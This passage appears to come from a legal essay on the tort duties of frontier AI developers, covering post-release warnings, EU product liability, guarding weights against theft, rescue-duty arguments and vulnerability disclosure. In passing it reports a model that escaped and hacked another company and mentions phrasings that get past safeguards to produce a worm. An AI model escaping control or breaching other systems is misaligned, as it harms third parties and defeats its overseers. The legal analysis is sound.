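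Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Competition is pushing in the same direction, so this could happen even without liability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October filing for its share sale to mean that the company will slow down only if the industry does.

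One reply to the objection is that a legislature can require the promise. California, New York and the European Union already make frontier developers publish safety frameworks. Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with those laws, and the February revision did not replace it. A developer covered by these laws cannot avoid making a promise by saying nothing, although it can still try to say as little as the law allows.

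Courts can also limit the duty to specific assurances that a company gives to people who could be expected to act on them. Bibas's one security guard and Slaughter's reading of the YOLO notices both support this limit, and Siler stressed that his ruling did not make every breach of a site's terms grounds for a lawsuit. Under such a rule, a developer could publish ambitious goals and miss some of them without taking on any extra duty.

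The rule has the awkward side effect of rewarding vague drafting. YOLO escaped partly because nobody could say what "inappropriate" meant. Customers with bargaining power can insist on precise terms, as the school buying chatbot accounts could. The hospital that thieves attack with a stolen model has no contract to negotiate, and the developer's ordinary duty of care protects its patients far more than anything in the developer's framework.

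## Duties that continue after release: warnings, updates and secure storage

Under section 39 of the Third Restatement, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was faultless. The harm must be "of a type characteristic of the conduct". For example, a driver whose car stalls on a dark road cannot ignore the danger to the drivers behind her, even if she was not careless and had promised nobody anything.

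Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed research on this rule for Jotwell in 2025, gives an example that closely resembles the late-discovery case. Mel lends his neighbour a car on Friday afternoon, reasonably believing it is sound. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish. Mel doesn't tell the neighbour, and the next morning the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he can be liable for not warning the neighbour. Similarly, a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device before its dangers were known must warn her once they are.

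Suppose, however, that Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, and Mike slips on the stairs on the way out. Bill owes him nothing under this rule, because falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of taking a friend to a game. The characteristic risks of a general-purpose AI model are less obvious, but developers have identified some of them through their own testing. A company that tests its models for the ability to help with cyberattacks can hardly claim that a cyberattack is an uncharacteristic result of releasing one. But the company would owe nothing under this rule to a user who burns her hand while following a chatbot's good recipe.

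Engstrom points out that on some roads the stranded driver may meet this duty by staying in the car and doing nothing.

Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025), in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, count 31 American jurisdictions where at least one court has applied the rule and none has rejected it. Yet courts rarely use it, even when the facts fit. They cite it often only in Texas and West Virginia. One possible reason is that judges and lawyers don't know about it, so lawyers don't argue it and judges see few precedents. Someone suing an AI developer could therefore rely on a widely accepted rule but would have few decisions showing how far it goes.

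### What a seller owes after the sale

Product law has its own, more detailed version, in a separate volume of the Restatement published in 1998. Under section 10, a seller must warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so, even if the product was not defective when it left the shop. A reasonable seller would give a warning if four conditions hold:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
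- the seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Section 11 makes a duty to recall a product much rarer. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if it acts carelessly after a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or after it volunteers to carry one out. The drafters feared that manufacturers would face enormous costs if they had to recall older versions after every safety improvement. They also thought government agencies were better placed than courts to judge whether a recall was worthwhile.

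These sections apply only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeal court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, while a California trial judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claims against them to proceed. If a court ruled that a chatbot was not a product, users could still rely on section 39, which applies to any conduct.

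### The late-discovery case on the developer's own servers

Suppose a developer tests a model carefully and releases it, then learns six months later that the model confuses two medicines with similar names when people write to it in Portuguese. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can easily meet the conditions about identifying and reaching people. It can email account holders or put a notice above the chat window, and users can act on the warning by checking with a pharmacist.

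But a warning is probably the least that a court would expect. A manufacturer that learns of a fault in a toaster has already sold it, whereas an AI developer supplies its model again each time the model answers a request. Every answer after the developer learns of a fault is therefore new conduct by a company that knows about the danger. The ordinary duty of care under section 7 covers that conduct, so an injured user does not need to rely on section 39.

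This also removes most of the difficulty about recalls, because the developer does not have to get anything back from anyone. It can block questions about the two medicines within hours, switch Portuguese speakers to an older version, or withdraw the model until retraining is finished. What reasonable care requires depends on the danger and on who relies on the model. If a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes, switching it off overnight could itself cause injuries, so a narrow block might be the more careful choice.

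The developer will often not know everyone at risk, because businesses build their own products on frontier models and the developer knows those businesses but not their customers. It would have to warn the businesses and rely on them to pass the warning on, although it could correct the model for everyone at once.

A dangerous ability needs different treatment from a flaw. Suppose the developer discovers that requests phrased a certain way get past the model's safeguards and produce a working computer worm. Section 10 assumes that the person who receives the warning wants to avoid the harm, but a public notice here would also show people who want to cause the harm how to do it. The likely victims are strangers whom the developer cannot identify. Reasonable care would mean closing the gap quickly and perhaps privately warning the companies and agencies that defend against such attacks.

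Section 10 also covers dangers that the seller "reasonably should know" about, so the duty does not depend entirely on what the developer learns. A developer that runs the model receives complaints and can see patterns in how people use it. If two hundred users report the same mistake about medicines and nobody reads the reports, the developer will struggle to argue that it did not know. Ramakrishnan adds that a company that makes every necessary update can still be careless after release, for instance by not monitoring how people use the model or how customers retrain it.

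### The late-discovery case with downloadable weights

Once a developer has published the weights, it can do far less. It can and should stop offering the download, because each copy it distributes after the discovery adds risk. It can also publish a notice and a corrected version, and contact the cloud companies that run the model for others. But it may not know who downloaded the weights, and someone who wants the worm will keep the old version even if people who use the model for medical questions install the correction.

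The duty under section 39 still applies but requires only what reasonable care can achieve, which may be very little. An injured person would usually do better to sue over the release itself. A developer that publishes weights knows it cannot correct mistakes later, which is a good reason to expect more testing beforehand than for a model it can withdraw. In the late-discovery case, though, the developer did test with reasonable care. If it also posted a prompt notice and a correction, people injured by the remaining copies probably have no negligence claim against it.

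This result is uncomfortable because giving up control reduces what the developer owes after release. The need to prove causation makes the problem worse. As Ramakrishnan explains, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of how people use it, while victims of an attack carried out with downloaded weights may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. A company that cared only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury can find that publishing the weights without a good reason was careless. Under strict liability a victim must also prove causation, but whether the release was careless does not matter.

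### Europe's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. An existing chatbot may not stay under the old rules for long, however, because the new directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied, even if the modification is a software update.

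The European Union's directive defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and applies whether people install the software or use it over the internet. Under the preamble, information such as the contents of an e-book is not a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines is only information. The injured user would reply that the defect was in the system that produced the answer. This seems the better reading, since under the preamble the makers of products that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

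Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect is due to software under their control or to the lack of an update necessary for safety. Under the directive, a product remains under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The preamble states that the directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates, so a company may leave a released model unchanged, but it must compensate people injured as a result.

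A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available anywhere while the manufacturer controlled the product. In the late-discovery case, the developer would want to use this defence for injuries that happened before it found the flaw. The defence might succeed if researchers had only just invented the method that revealed the flaw, but it looks weak if the developer found the flaw by running an ordinary test in another language. It does not cover injuries after the discovery, and member states may remove it for particular kinds of product if they can justify the removal.

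The directive does not cover open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside commercial activity. A university laboratory that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services would find the exemption harder to claim. Some published models may not count as open source, because their makers restrict what people may do with them.

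If the directive does apply to a downloadable model, it is debatable whether the developer still controls the model, because the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. The preamble excuses a manufacturer when the owner fails to install an update that the manufacturer supplied. A developer would therefore have a good defence if it posted a correction promptly, but not if it posted nothing. Section 39 would require something similar, although the European victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

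The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, they must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the company may try to rebut the presumption. Any injured person can claim, including someone who never used the product. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Companies and hospitals cannot claim for their own losses, so if a worm shut down a hospital's computers, injured patients might be able to claim but the hospital could not.

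### Guarding a model against thieves

If a criminal steals a model and uses it to harm someone, the developer will say that the criminal created the danger. UPMC, a hospital group, made the same argument before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). UPMC required its staff to provide personal information, including social security numbers and bank details, and kept it on computers connected to the internet. Hackers stole the records of all 62,000 current and former employees, and criminals used some of them to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had no proper encryption, firewalls or system for checking who was logging in.

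UPMC argued that it had merely possessed the data and was accused only of failing to stop a crime. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim, partly because he expected hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal by two votes to one. Justice Baer, writing for the Supreme Court majority, disagreed. Collecting the data and storing it without adequate security were UPMC's own acts, and the employees had sufficiently alleged that those acts created the risk of a breach. Because this was an existing duty applied to new facts, the court did not need to weigh the policy factors it uses to decide whether to create a new one. The hackers' crime did not remove the duty, because weak security gives criminals an opportunity that a company should expect them to take.

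The reasoning fits a developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly. But the people suing UPMC were its employees, while the patients in a hospital that a worm shuts down are strangers to the developer. In a separate opinion in *Dittman, B., Aplt. v. UPMC* (2018), Chief Justice Saylor agreed that the claim should proceed but based the duty on the special relationship between employer and employee. He was uneasy about the majority's broader duty to the public at large. The hospital's patients would have a claim under the majority's reasoning but not under Saylor's.

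*Dittman* is also limited because the court was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019), which represents business interests, suggested that the decision might prove an outlier because appeal courts in other states had already reasoned the other way.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a narrower approach the same year in *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.*, the stolen-car case. In July 2006, two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana went looking for valuables in unlocked cars and found one at a garage with its keys in the ashtray. The older boy, who was 16, had no licence and had never driven on a road. He drove off with his 15-year-old friend, J, and crashed on the highway, leaving J with a catastrophic brain injury. The jury put 37 per cent of the responsibility on the garage, more than on the driver or on his mother, who had supplied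 some of the alcohol.

The Supreme Court overturned that result by seven votes to two. Justice Karakatsanis accepted that the garage should have known that someone might steal the car, but found that J had no evidence that it should also have foreseen dangerous driving, such as a reason to expect that the thieves would be young. Justice Brown, dissenting, thought it foreseeable that leaving the keys in an unlocked car could get somebody hurt.

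According to a note by the law firm Cox & Palmer, *Supreme Court Of Canada Clarifies The Scope Of Existing Duties Of Care* (2018), the majority also declined to find a positive duty to secure the cars because cars are not inherently dangerous. In *Car garage does not owe duty to teenager injured in stolen car* (Wilbur, 2018), the garage's lawyer said the decision confirmed that a car is not like a loaded gun. Frontier models are harder to classify. Most people use them for harmless work, as they do cars, but some models can also do things their developers consider too dangerous to offer the public.

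Anthrax may be the better comparison for a model like that. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory holding anthrax must take care to stop others from stealing it and using it to kill. He finds that courts sometimes refuse, for policy reasons, to hold defendants liable for other people's crimes, but often decline to make that exception when someone steals a dangerous thing and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable.

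### What the developer should have foreseen

Under the Canadian test, people harmed by a stolen model would have to show that the developer should have foreseen both the theft and the kind of harm they suffered.

The theft of a model's weights should be easy to foresee. Frontier models are very expensive to train, and developers publish plans for protecting them. Ramakrishnan quotes a news report that OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, carried one model's weights to the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A company that takes such precautions expects that someone might try to steal the weights.

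Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on what the developer knew about the model. In earlier cases about stolen cars, courts relied on evidence such as thefts around bars at closing time or previous thefts by minors, according to Goodmans' *Supreme Court Of Canada Discusses Negligence And Duty Of Care In* (2018). For a model, the equivalent would be the developer's own test results, a warning from its security staff, or an attempted break-in by a group known for attacking hospitals. van der Merwe and colleagues add that public warnings by AI experts and developers' own acknowledgements of the danger tend to make misuse foreseeable. If the thieves instead sold the stolen model as a cheap companion chatbot and it encouraged a lonely customer to harm himself, the tests for cyberattacks would prove little, and his family would need evidence that the developer knew how the model behaved without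 its usual safeguards.

A developer is not careless merely because it could have foreseen the theft of its model's weights. A foreign intelligence service might steal them however well the developer guarded them, and a jury could decide that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The victims have a much better case if an employee walked out with the weights on a portable drive because the developer had not restricted who could copy them.

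Even a developer that guarded its model carefully has duties once it discovers the theft, because it built the model that criminals now hold and section 39 does not require it to have been at fault. Pennsylvania already requires organisations to notify people after a breach of their personal data, but an AI developer has no list of the people the stolen model may endanger. Reasonable care would more likely mean quickly telling the authorities, describing the model's dangerous abilities to network defenders, and helping them recognise attacks that use it. AI statutes may impose security and reporting duties of their own.

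### Thefts and internal use under product law

American product law would probably not help people harmed by a stolen model. As Ramakrishnan points out, it covers harm from products that somebody sells or distributes commercially, and a developer does neither when a thief copies its weights. The same gap exists if a developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester's employees, and one of those employees steals it.

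Product law also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using an unreleased model as a sales agent on online message boards, where it encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks the brother. The brother could sue for negligence but not under product law. Ramakrishnan also reports a real case of harm from internal use, in which a model escaped and hacked into another company.

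The European directive has a similar gap, though it may be smaller. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service, and the preamble expressly excuses it if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. That fits the theft of an unreleased model well. If the developer already offers the model to the public, its liability is less clear, because it put the product on the market but not the thief's copy. Internal use may be covered in some cases, because the directive counts people who make a product for their own use as manufacturers, and a product goes into service when somebody first uses it commercially within the Union. A model that a company uses for its work in Dublin could therefore be covered, while one that it uses only in San Francisco probably would not be.

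The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate about who should answer for harm during testing and before commercial release. By late October 2026, the centrist parties in the European Parliament had split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, a European injured by a stolen or unreleased model will usually have to prove fault under national law, which the product directive leaves in place.

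## Arguments against affirmative duties, and the replies

The common-law rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger is unpopular. Scordato, in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue*, defends it at length but concedes that it conflicts with ordinary morality and with the law in the rest of the world. Its defenders usually have in mind a passer-by who sees a drowning swimmer. Some of their arguments are weaker, and others stronger, when the bystander is an AI company.

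### Liberty

The law professor Richard Epstein published a detailed defence of the rule in 1973. He argued that people should pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless, unless one of a few recognised excuses applies. It follows that someone who did not cause a harm owes nothing, however easily he could have prevented it. Epstein accepted that a refusal to help can be outrageous, but thought it deserved moral censure rather than a lawsuit.

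He also argued that a duty to rescue would have no stopping point. A court that can order a bystander to throw a rope could also order a rich man to give to charity whenever someone would almost certainly die without the money. Paying the rescuer would not solve the problem, because a person in danger could then force a stranger to work for him by offering a fair price.

Weinrib argues against Epstein's principle that liability depends only on causing harm. Railways, employers and shopkeepers already have to help people whose danger they did not cause, so anyone who accepts the principle must either reject those duties or admit that liability has another basis. He also separates duty from heroism. We blame someone who refuses to throw a rope to a drowning person, but not a passer-by who stays out of a burning house, which suggests that throwing the rope is an obligation.

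Weinrib takes the missing stopping point more seriously, calling it the most powerful objection to a duty to rescue. He answers with a duty of easy rescue that applies only when someone is in danger and another person can remove the danger without significant sacrifice. To show that this duty would not grow into compulsory charity, he points to bargains that courts refuse to enforce. In *Post v. Jones* (1857), the US Supreme Court refused to enforce the terms that rescuers had imposed on whalers marooned in the Arctic. A court would likewise not enforce a drowning swimmer's promise to give his life savings to a man with a rope. Because the law already denies rescuers the freedom to drive a bargain in an emergency, a duty to help takes away little freedom that the law protects. Charity is different, because the law does protect people's freedom to spend their money as they like, and a welfare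 system can collect and distribute money more cheaply than a court that hears one lawsuit at a time.

English judges drew a similar line in 1971, after squatters moved into empty houses that a London borough was keeping for redevelopment. The squatters pleaded necessity because the housing shortage had left them nowhere else to go. The judges ruled against them, and one limited the plea to "an urgent situation of imminent peril". Weinrib thinks courts could apply a duty of easy rescue with the same restraint. The duty would be vague at the edges, but judges already manage the same vagueness in duress and necessity.

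His test has mixed results for AI developers. Security firms sell audits of other people's software, so searching for flaws has a market price, and by his reasoning a developer has no duty to examine strangers' programs for free. But a developer that has already found a serious flaw and will reveal it only for a large fee behaves much like the whalers' rescuers, and telling the owner would take almost no effort. A duty of easy rescue could therefore require a developer to report a danger it already knows about, although a flaw that nobody has begun to exploit is less of an emergency than a drowning.

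Epstein's principle would also serve developers poorly. It would free them from any duty to help strangers, but make them liable for the harm they cause even when they were not careless. In the faulty-advice case, the user would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. A company that wants both a bystander's freedom not to help and ordinary negligence rules for everything else needs a different argument. It also has less personal freedom to lose than a passer-by, since its staff are at work and it can spread the cost of a duty over its customers.

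### Choosing whom to sue

Even if requiring easy rescue threatens nobody's liberty, a court still has to decide who should have acted. When fifty people watch a swimmer drown, all are equally to blame, so suing only one of them seems unfair. Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, treat this as a question of cost. On a crowded beach, courts would often make mistakes about who could have helped.

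Weinrib replies that courts already handle accidents with several wrongdoers. The victim recovers only once, and whoever pays can claim a share from the others.

The objection that courts would struggle to pick out one rescuer is weaker when a developer alone knows about a danger than it is for the people on the beach. Landes and Posner observe that courts can identify the right rescuer much more easily when one person caused the emergency, even without fault. Exclusive knowledge makes the choice just as easy. If a developer's staff read a user's plan for an attack, or its model finds a flaw that nobody else has noticed, the developer is the only candidate, and its logs record who saw what and when.

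The difficulty returns if developers have a duty to look for dangers. Several developers may have models good enough to find a given flaw. If none of them looks, a victim has no more reason to sue one than another, and each can reply that the software's maker should have looked first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's effort to secure widely used software, many AI companies will soon have models as capable as the one Anthropic was using to find flaws. All of these companies would have a duty to look, whereas a duty to report would apply only to those that had found something.

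### Driving rescuers away

Landes and Posner think it is uncertain whether a duty to rescue would produce more rescues. They treat liability as a tax on going where other people get into trouble. If strong swimmers can choose between a beach where people sometimes need help and a park where nobody does, those who only slightly prefer the beach will go to the park if the law makes them liable for failing to help. Each strong swimmer who stays is then more likely to encounter someone drowning, which raises the tax on staying. Eventually, even people who would have helped without a legal duty may leave.

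The number of rescues depends on how often a capable person is nearby and how often that person helps. Suppose that, without a duty, a capable person is nearby in 80 of every 100 emergencies and helps in 70 per cent of those, saving 56 people. Suppose also that a duty raises the share who help to 95 per cent. If capable people are still nearby in 70 emergencies, about 67 people survive, but if so many stay away to avoid the duty that they are nearby in only 50, about 48 survive. With these figures, the duty saves more people only if capable people are nearby in at least 59 of every 100 emergencies.

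Landes and Posner expect professionals to react most strongly. Salvage companies, for example, earn their living by rescuing ships, and a duty to do it without pay would drive them into other work. This tax on rescuers matters much less where helping takes little effort or risk, and they note that continental European laws generally require only rescues of that kind. Grush's *The inefficiency of the no-duty-to-rescue rule* responds directly to them and concludes that the existing no-duty rule is the inefficient one.

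The value of a duty also depends on how often people fail to help without one. The law professor David Hyman spent more than four years searching records for his 2006 study, *Rescue Without Law*. Among other questions, he examined how often rescuers are hurt or killed and whether people help more often in states with a general duty to rescue (Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota at the time), as he explains in *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* on The Volokh Conspiracy. According to the Illinois News Bureau, his university's news service, the findings contradict the common belief that Americans are more likely to look away than to help.

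If people usually help without legal pressure, a duty can add only a few rescues, and it could do more harm than good by deterring even a small number of rescuers. But Hyman could count only cases he could verify, and a rescue is more likely to leave a record than a failure to help. He also studied individuals who came across fires, robberies and drownings, whereas a company's managers answer to investors and weigh costs that a bystander would not consider. His findings are therefore weak evidence that AI companies will help unprompted.

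AI companies can also avoid these situations much more easily than individuals can. Few people would stop going to the beach for fear of a lawsuit, but a company can stop reading flagged conversations or scanning other people's software, and its customers may never notice. The closest thing to a test of whether a duty leads to avoidance comes from American therapists. Edwards found that homicides rose after states required therapists to warn potential victims, although that does not prove the duty was the cause.

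Volokh (1999), in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law*, objects that discussions of such duties usually divide people into Good and Bad Samaritans, when there are at least five kinds. People who hesitate are one complication. Suppose a reviewer at an AI company dismisses a conversation in June and has second thoughts in August. A duty to report would make her call to the police evidence that the company had broken the law for two months, and its lawyers may prefer that she not call. A statute could remove much of this problem by protecting companies that report late but before anyone is hurt.

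### Discouraging developers from looking

A company can sometimes protect itself by not learning about a danger to others, as Ramakrishnan describes in the case of dangerous products. If a company tests its product, the results may later be used as evidence that the product injured someone. They also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages, extra sums that courts award to punish outrageous conduct. Careful testing can also help the company's defence, and fear of bad publicity would discourage some testing even if nobody could sue. But the prospect of lawsuits makes companies more tempted not to test.

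He thinks the problem may be worse for frontier AI. American regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls for cars, chemicals and consumer goods, but he sees no comparable regime for AI development. Developers also employ most of the leading experts, so the public depends on them to investigate dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as models that escape human control or help to make biological weapons. He warns against assuming either that AI companies care only about money or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

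Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer's model has a hazard that would cause $500 million of harm. If the hazard is real and the company has not tested for it, there is a 20 per cent chance that a court will hold the company liable. Not testing therefore costs the company $10 million on average (10 per cent of 20 per cent of $500 million). A test costs $2 million. If it reveals the hazard, the company has to spend $150 million on a fix, which adds $15 million on average. Testing costs $17 million in total, so a company that cares only about money does not test, although testing would avert $50 million of expected harm.

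A duty that applies only once a company knows of a hazard does not solve this problem. After a test reveals the hazard, the result is on file, and the chance of liability might rise to 90 per cent. Leaving the hazard alone would then cost the company $450 million on average, so it pays $150 million for the fix. The duty works after a test, but the company can foresee the expense and prefers not to test.

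Now suppose the law requires the test, and victims can win by showing that the company skipped it. If this raises the chance of liability to 60 per cent, not testing has an expected cost of $30 million and testing still costs $17 million, so the company tests. With these figures, the duty changes the company's decision if it raises the chance of liability above 34 per cent.

The knowledge argument therefore counts against a duty that begins only when a company learns something, and it supports a duty to investigate. But a company could meet that duty with a weak test that finds nothing, so it matters who judges the tests. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injures someone, if it failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or employed no credible outside investigators. If the harm was catastrophic and the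 developer had employed no such investigators, its officers and directors might have to pay compensation themselves.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be a partial cure at most, partly because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the harm in the example were a thousand times greater, at $500 billion, the fix cost a hundred times more, at $15 billion, and the company were worth $20 billion. Even with a 60 per cent chance of losing in court, the company could lose only its $20 billion, so not testing would cost it $1.2 billion on average, while testing would cost about $1.5 billion. It would again decide not to test, although a test would avert $50 billion of expected harm. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take greater risks because it has little left to lose. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and must give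 independent bodies the power to check their work before anyone is hurt.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers have helped start car recalls, and the first suits over chatbots have produced detailed allegations about how companies make decisions. Several families claim that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing for one model to a week to launch it a day before a Google product. A company that expects lawyers to question its staff has some reason to test properly, because its employees can describe the tests it skipped.

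### Losing the benefits

A developer receives only part of the value its models create. The rest goes to users and to people who never deal with the company. Ramakrishnan considers these "externalized benefits" a good reason to be careful about extending liability. Suppose that a chatbot's answers to medical questions earn its developer $20 million a year, are worth a further $200 million to users, and cause $50 million of injuries that no reasonable precaution would prevent. People as a whole are much better off with the service. But if the developer had to pay for every injury, it would lose $30 million a year and probably make the model refuse medical questions.

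This is a good objection to a duty to prevent every injury, but a much weaker one to a duty of reasonable care, which would let the developer in the example continue. However, a jury sees the injured person and not the thousands who got a good answer, so a nervous developer may be more cautious than the law requires. An affirmative duty can also burden people it is not meant to affect, such as harmless users who lose privacy when companies have to look for dangerous ones.

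Holding a model back does not always mean losing its benefits, though. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave access to about 50 partners, many of which maintain important software. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used it to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. Organisations outside the partnership had to wait, and some were presumably running software with flaws that the model could have found. Limited access therefore preserved much of the benefit, but favoured organisations that Anthropic already considered important.

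### A flaw in another company's software

The objections are strongest in the bystander case, where the developer may have no contract with the software's maker and usually gains little if somebody fixes the flaw. Some developers look for such flaws anyway. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. On 2 November 2026 the totals were as follows.

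| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that check | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Telling a maintainer about a flaw is an easy rescue, but it stops being easy when there are several thousand flaws and hundreds of maintainers. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to reproduce the findings, judge their severity and write the reports, but many of the flaws that people have confirmed remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. In May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and another 827 confirmed ones were waiting.

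Maintainers are short of capacity too. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Mistaken reports also take up their time. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a maintainer who received five findings, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. If the law required developers to immediately report every possible flaw their models found, software could become less safe, because maintainers would spend their time sorting reports instead of writing patches.

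A court would also have to decide when a developer "knows" about a flaw. If a flaw counts as known once a model flags it, Anthropic knew about nearly 38,000. If a person must confirm it first, the number is about 6,000, but a developer could then avoid the duty by confirming fewer. In November, roughly 28,000 possible flaws were still waiting to be checked or reported. Suppose attackers use one of them to shut down a hospital. The patients' lawyers would ask for Anthropic's list, and the company's cheapest protection against the next lawsuit would be to scan fewer projects. That would harm strangers who didn't know the company had cut back its scanning. The arguments about incentives and knowledge are very convincing in this case.

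So far, Anthropic has not behaved like the company in those arguments. Its public ledger holds 7,349 entries, each a dated digital fingerprint of one finding, and the company adds some of them before it tells the maintainer. When it later publishes the details, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint. An injured person could also use these records to show what the company knew and when. But nobody has established a duty to report, and Anthropic might make fewer records public if each entry could lead to a lawsuit.

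Telling the public can also do damage. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before the company shares the details. They have 90 days for flaws reported before the end of 2026. For flaws reported later, they will have 30 days if the flaw is serious, 45 if it is not, and seven if attackers are already using it. Anthropic may allow extra time when a maintainer is making progress, and it generally waits 30 days after a patch appears before publishing full technical details.

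A deadline for publishing a software flaw puts pressure on a slow maintainer to fix it, but details of an unpatched flaw help attackers as well as defenders. A developer that publishes them carelessly has added to the danger, so the ordinary duty of care applies. It may run a greater legal risk than a developer that found the same flaw and told nobody. Weinrib noticed this oddity in the law of rescue, where a person who helps badly may be liable while one who walks past is not. He thought a duty to rescue would remove it.

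The same policy covers closed-source software, whose code the owner keeps private, only if Anthropic has authorisation to examine it. The bystander case concerns a program that another company sells, so its code may well be private. A duty to search such programs would require developers to examine products whose owners may not want them to, so Epstein's worry about liberty would apply to the owner as well as the developer.

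A narrow duty would avoid most of these difficulties. A developer that has confirmed a serious flaw would have to tell the maintainer privately and within a reasonable time, starting with the worst flaws. It would have good reason to delay if the maintainer could not handle more reports. The developer would remain free to decide how much software to scan. The weakness in the testing example would therefore remain, since a developer that never scans would owe nothing. This seems tolerable for other people's software, because the developer did not create the danger, but it would not be tolerable for the developer's own models.

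If the developer instead releases a model that can find the same flaws for anyone who asks, the ordinary duty of care already covers the release. In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. People harmed by a model released without such safeguards could cite that statement as evidence of carelessness.

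## Five ways the law could set developers' duties

Legislatures don't have to wait for judges to decide what AI developers owe the public. They can write a duty into a statute, remove one that courts have recognised, or make companies pay for injuries whether or not they broke any duty. The proposals for frontier AI draw on five regimes:

- negligence alone, under which a developer must take reasonable care not to injure people through its own conduct, and owes nothing more
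- negligence plus court-made duties, under which judges can also require it to protect people from some dangers it did not create, as they have required of therapists and universities
- knowledge-triggered duties to warn, report or fix, which begin when the developer learns of a danger
- a duty to prevent, under which a statute makes the developer look for severe dangers and reduce them before anyone is hurt
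- strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm its models cause, however careful it was, but need not protect anyone from other dangers.

Real laws often mix these. The table gives the main ones, with the words that set out what a developer must do.

| Law or bill | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | Can victims sue under it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "take reasonable care" to prevent critical harms | State attorney general | No | Vetoed in September 2024 |
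| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and "publish" a safety framework; "report" incidents | State attorney general | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same verbs as SB 53 | State attorney general | No | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate" systemic risks; "report" serious incidents | European Commission | No | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
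| Federal AI LEAD Act | Use "reasonable care" in design and warnings | Federal and state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs | Yes | Bill introduced in September 2025 |
| Rhode Island S0358 | Pay for certain injuries its model causes | Private plaintiffs | Yes, unless they were using the model | Before a state Senate committee in June 2025 |

### Keeping negligence, and changing it

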